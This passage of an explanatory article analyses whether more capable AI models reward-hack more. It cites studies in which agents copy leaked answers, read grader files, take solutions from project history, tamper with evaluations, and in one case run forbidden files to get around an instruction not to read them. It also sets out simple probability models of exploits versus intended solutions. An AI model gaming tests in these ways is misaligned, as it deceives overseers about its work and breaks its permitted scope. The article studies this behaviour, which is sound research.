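Exploits vary widely in how well they score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure, but exploits clearly raised the score a lot.

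An exploit can also take much less work than the intended solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this properly took about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of precomputed answers and copied them with two commands.

Weak models often can't make their shortcuts work. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied science and mathematics problems on which models guessed an answer or searched for it numerically when they should have derived it. Their results imply that GPT-4.1 got the right answer with 7 percent of its shortcuts and 14 percent of its other solutions. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 43 and 42 percent. Shortcuts were therefore less accurate than other solutions for the weaker model, but about as accurate for the stronger one.

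### Two routes to a high score

Suppose each attempt finds an exploit with probability *e*, an intended solution with probability *i*, and neither the rest of the time. The search may miss any number of times before its first success, so the chance that this success is an exploit is

*e* + (1 − *e* − *i*)*e* + (1 − *e* − *i*)²*e* + … = *e*/(*e* + *i*).

If an exploit has probability *e* = 0.001 and the intended solution has probability *i* = 0.00001, the first success is an exploit 99 percent of the time. If a better search raises *e* to 0.01 and *i* to 0.1, this falls to 9 percent. If it instead raises *e* to 0.1 and *i* to 0.01, the figure is still 91 percent. The intended solution's probability rises 1,000-fold and the exploit's only 100-fold, but the exploit was so much more likely at the start that it is still 10 times as likely as the intended solution.

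A search can find more exploits while exploits make up a smaller share of its successes. In 1,000 attempts, the original search finds one exploit on average and almost never an intended solution. The search with *e* = 0.01 and *i* = 0.1 finds an average of ten exploits and 100 intended solutions. The second search is worse if we count exploits, but much safer if we pick one of its successes at random, because only about 9% of them are exploits, compared with nearly all of the original search's.

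Smarter search did not consistently produce more exploits in the earlier cases. Stronger basic skills probably kept one Minecraft agent from relying on phantom crafting, but the language model's reward in NetHack helped an agent reach the hallucination exploit. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores on large programming tasks, though the gaps never disappeared.

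### How a higher-scoring exploit wins later

The first success matters most when the search stops there, as it does in many program repair tools. It matters less in best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring sample. Suppose exploits score 1.2 and intended solutions score 1, with *e* = 0.01 and *i* = 0.1. The first success is an exploit only 9 percent of the time, but best-of-100 returns an exploit 63 percent of the time and best-of-500 returns one 99 percent of the time.

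Training can drift towards the exploit in a similar way. Suppose each round multiplies every solution's share by exp(score) and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If the exploit scores 0.2 higher than the intended solution, each round multiplies the ratio of exploits to intended solutions by exp(0.2), or about 1.22. A ratio that starts at one to ten reaches about ten to one after 23 rounds.

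A pass-or-fail test removes this advantage, because every solution that passes gets the same score. An exploit can still spread if it passes more reliably than honest attempts.

### Larger agents and sudden shifts

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of whether more capable agents exploit misspecified rewards more, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulated environments, where the agents drove cars in traffic, set social distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine measured scores that differed from the intended objective in known ways.

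The researchers mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also tried three other ways of making agents more capable, each in one environment: longer training in Riverraid, finer control of acceleration in the traffic simulation, and more test results in the epidemic simulation. With five of the nine scores, larger networks did worse on the intended objective. In four of those five, performance dropped suddenly at a certain network size, which the researchers call a phase transition.

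One of these cases involved a self-driving car joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but measured average speed. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. If ten highway cars slow from 30 to 26 metres per second to let the car in, and it also drives at 26, the average speed of the 11 cars is 26. If the car never moves and the others stay at 30, the average is 300/11, or about 27.3, so stopping scores higher even though that car never completes its commute.

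Finer control of acceleration and more epidemic test results each left the measured score about the same but worsened performance on the intended objective. Extra capability can therefore do harm even without raising the score, which the original argument doesn't account for.

Larger networks did no such harm with the other four scores. In one version of Riverraid, agents earned points for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the intended objective was the game's own score. Agents with larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so both scores improved. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without flying.

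Pan and colleagues kept the training algorithm the same within each environment, which isolated the effect of capability better than most later comparisons of language models do. But they chose scores that were likely to go wrong, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often this happens elsewhere. Their agents also had no way of knowing what the designers wanted, whereas a language model can often infer it from the task.

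### What sibling models can show

Thaman gave 13 language models tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. Each task had an honest solution, but the agents could also skip steps, read files meant for the grader or tamper with the evaluation. Five of the models show how loosely exploitation follows ability:

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
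| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 used exploits, so a model's ability isn't enough to predict how often it uses them.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining. V3's later training consisted mainly of imitating good answers, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The difference between 0.6 and 13.9 percent must come from what happened after pretraining, but the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused it. Thaman didn't test the model that both started from, so it is also possible that imitating good answers lowered V3's rate. The two models may also differ in their training data.

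The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The sample sizes imply about 275 observations per model, so the rates correspond to roughly two exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero. The breakdown by task type is harder to trust because it gives V3 rates of 0.4 to 0.8 percent, yet there are so few observations of each type that a single exploit would produce a rate above 1 percent.

Other sibling pairs show the same pattern. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning. In its eight settings, a model could, for example, log an invalid sale to meet its quota or withhold a rating link from an angry customer. Exploit rates rose by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. The increase averaged 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others, perhaps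 because the models had trained on programming problems and learned exploits from them.

Some of the increase came from greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything. That part supports the claim that smarter systems hack more.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also let the same models reason for longer, which is closer to giving one search more effort. All six models exploited more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. Two Claude models exploited as much or more with no reasoning, so exploitation doesn't consistently increase with reasoning.

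### Harder tasks

In the two-route model, a harder task lowers *i*, so if *e* stays the same, exploits become a larger share of successes. Thaman tested something close to this by making the honest solutions harder while leaving the same exploits available. The typical honest solution went from 12 commands to 23, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent, V3's from 0.6 to 3.9 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0 to 1.2 percent.

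A longer task also gives an agent more chances to open a forbidden file. If each command had the same small chance of opening one, nearly twice as many commands would nearly double the exploit rate. This could explain all of R1-Zero's increase, but only part of V3's, which was more than sixfold.

Ren and colleagues found the same pattern with scientific shortcuts. Models took them on 2 percent of textbook problems, 28 percent of competition problems and 37 percent of problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. The type of answer mattered too. Among the difficult benchmarks, the lowest rate was 16 percent, on one of the hardest, which asks for physics formulas. A formula is probably harder to guess and check than a whole number, which would make *e* low as well.

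*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that every model tested except Claude Opus 4.8 searched for leaked answers on a set of 20 difficult programming tasks. They did so mostly on the harder tasks, and the searches couldn't succeed because Gui had removed the answers. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak answers. The experiment didn't include any training, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

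A more capable model should need exploits less often on the same tasks. But people tend to give more capable models harder tasks, which keeps *i* low.

### Exploit rates of recent models

The most informative comparison across generations comes from Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, who examined records of successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which they found deliberate exploitation relevant to the score.

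| Developer | Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The exploit rate rose as models got smarter up to the summer of 2026, then fell with the next model from each company. The figures before that fall looked like strong support for the claim that smarter models hack more. Both changes are much larger than sampling error, although zero exploits in 96 tasks is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent.

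Most of the decline came from one exploit, in which an agent copied the official solution from the project's version history. Across five benchmarks, Luo and colleagues found 84 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for GPT-6 Astra. They warn that the test set-ups differed, so some newer models may have had less access to the history. More attempts also raise a model's rate, because a task counted as exploited if any successful attempt on it used an exploit.

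A model that stops exploiting a task may fail it, and the task's removal from the comparison could also distort the results. This explains little of the decline in Anthropic's results. Fable 5 had exploited 67 percent of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, while Fable 5.1 exploited 11 percent of them.

Other tests also found a high rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and a lower one for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. noze's article *GPT-6 Astra* reports on an OpenAI test of whether agents given very hard or impossible tasks exceed their permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

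OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the improvement to changes ranging from the pretraining data to how reinforcement learning was graded. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The company cautions that a test without failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

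OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning. Luo and colleagues required evidence of intent, so they could have missed some exploits as a result. This explains the drop in copied solutions less well, because the commands an agent uses to read a project's history remain in the record.

Different tests can give opposite impressions of the same models. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four recent models on two existing benchmarks. The models hacked 78 to 100 percent of tasks on ImpossibleBench, where passing requires breaking the specification, but at most 2 percent on EvilGenie, another programming benchmark. GLM-5.2 hacked least of the four on ImpossibleBench but most on the researchers' own benchmark. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found more shortcuts from Claude Opus 4.8 than from Opus 4.7, but Gui found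 almost nothing suspicious in Opus 4.8's programming work.

### Knowing that a solution is unwanted

A model that understands its designers could use fewer exploits, but only if it acts on that understanding. The chance of an exploit per attempt can be written as

*e* = *d* × *a*,

where *d* is the chance that the model notices the exploit and *a* is the chance that it uses an exploit it has noticed. Greater ability should raise *d*. Suppose a new model notices an exploit in 50 percent of attempts instead of 1 percent, but uses it only 1 percent of the time instead of 80 percent. Then *e* falls from 0.8 to 0.5 percent, even though the model is far better at finding exploits. A change of this kind could be behind the reversal in 2026, but none of the studies measured *d* and *a* separately.

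Roth and colleagues tested how much it helps to tell a model what its designers don't want. They put a folder with the solution and the grader's tests into each of 89 programming environments and recorded whether the agent opened those files. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5 percent of tasks. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions cut this to 15.9 percent, a hint about an information leak cut it to 5.7 percent, and an instruction not to read solutions or tests cut it to zero.

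The first of these figures may partly reflect ignorance that the files weren't meant to be used, since a note in the folder described them but didn't forbid reading them. Claude Opus 5 opened one, told the user, and offered to redo the task without it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7 percent of tasks without a warning and 59.8 percent with the general warning, a difference that could be due to chance. It still opened them in 16.3 percent of tasks when the prompt explicitly told it not to read the folder, so ignorance can't explain its behavior. GLM-5.2 got around the same instruction in one task, reasoning that it could run the files as long as it didn't read them.

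A model's written reasoning doesn't always show whether it knew an exploit was unwanted. In Thaman's experiments, models that showed their reasoning gave an explicit justification for 72 percent of their exploits, often describing the exploit as an efficient way to finish the task. Such a model may not have known the exploit was unwanted, or it may have talked itself into using it.

Avoiding exploits also doesn't make the intended solution easier. Ren and colleagues told three models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. With the strictest instructions, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22.3 to 6.9 percent, and the models declined 22.5 percent of problems. The share they solved properly fell slightly, from 34.7 to 31.3 percent. On competition mathematics, one version of the instructions raised the share solved properly from 51.9 to 56.2 percent, presumably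 because more of those problems were within the models' ability.

A model's understanding that an exploit is unwanted gives even less protection during reinforcement learning if it doesn't affect the reward, because updates still make rewarded exploits more likely. For example, the untrained Qwen3-4B almost never used the run_tests() exploit, but training amplified it. A model less inclined to hack may take longer to get there, but in SimHack a lower initial hacking rate didn't always mean a later onset of frequent hacking.
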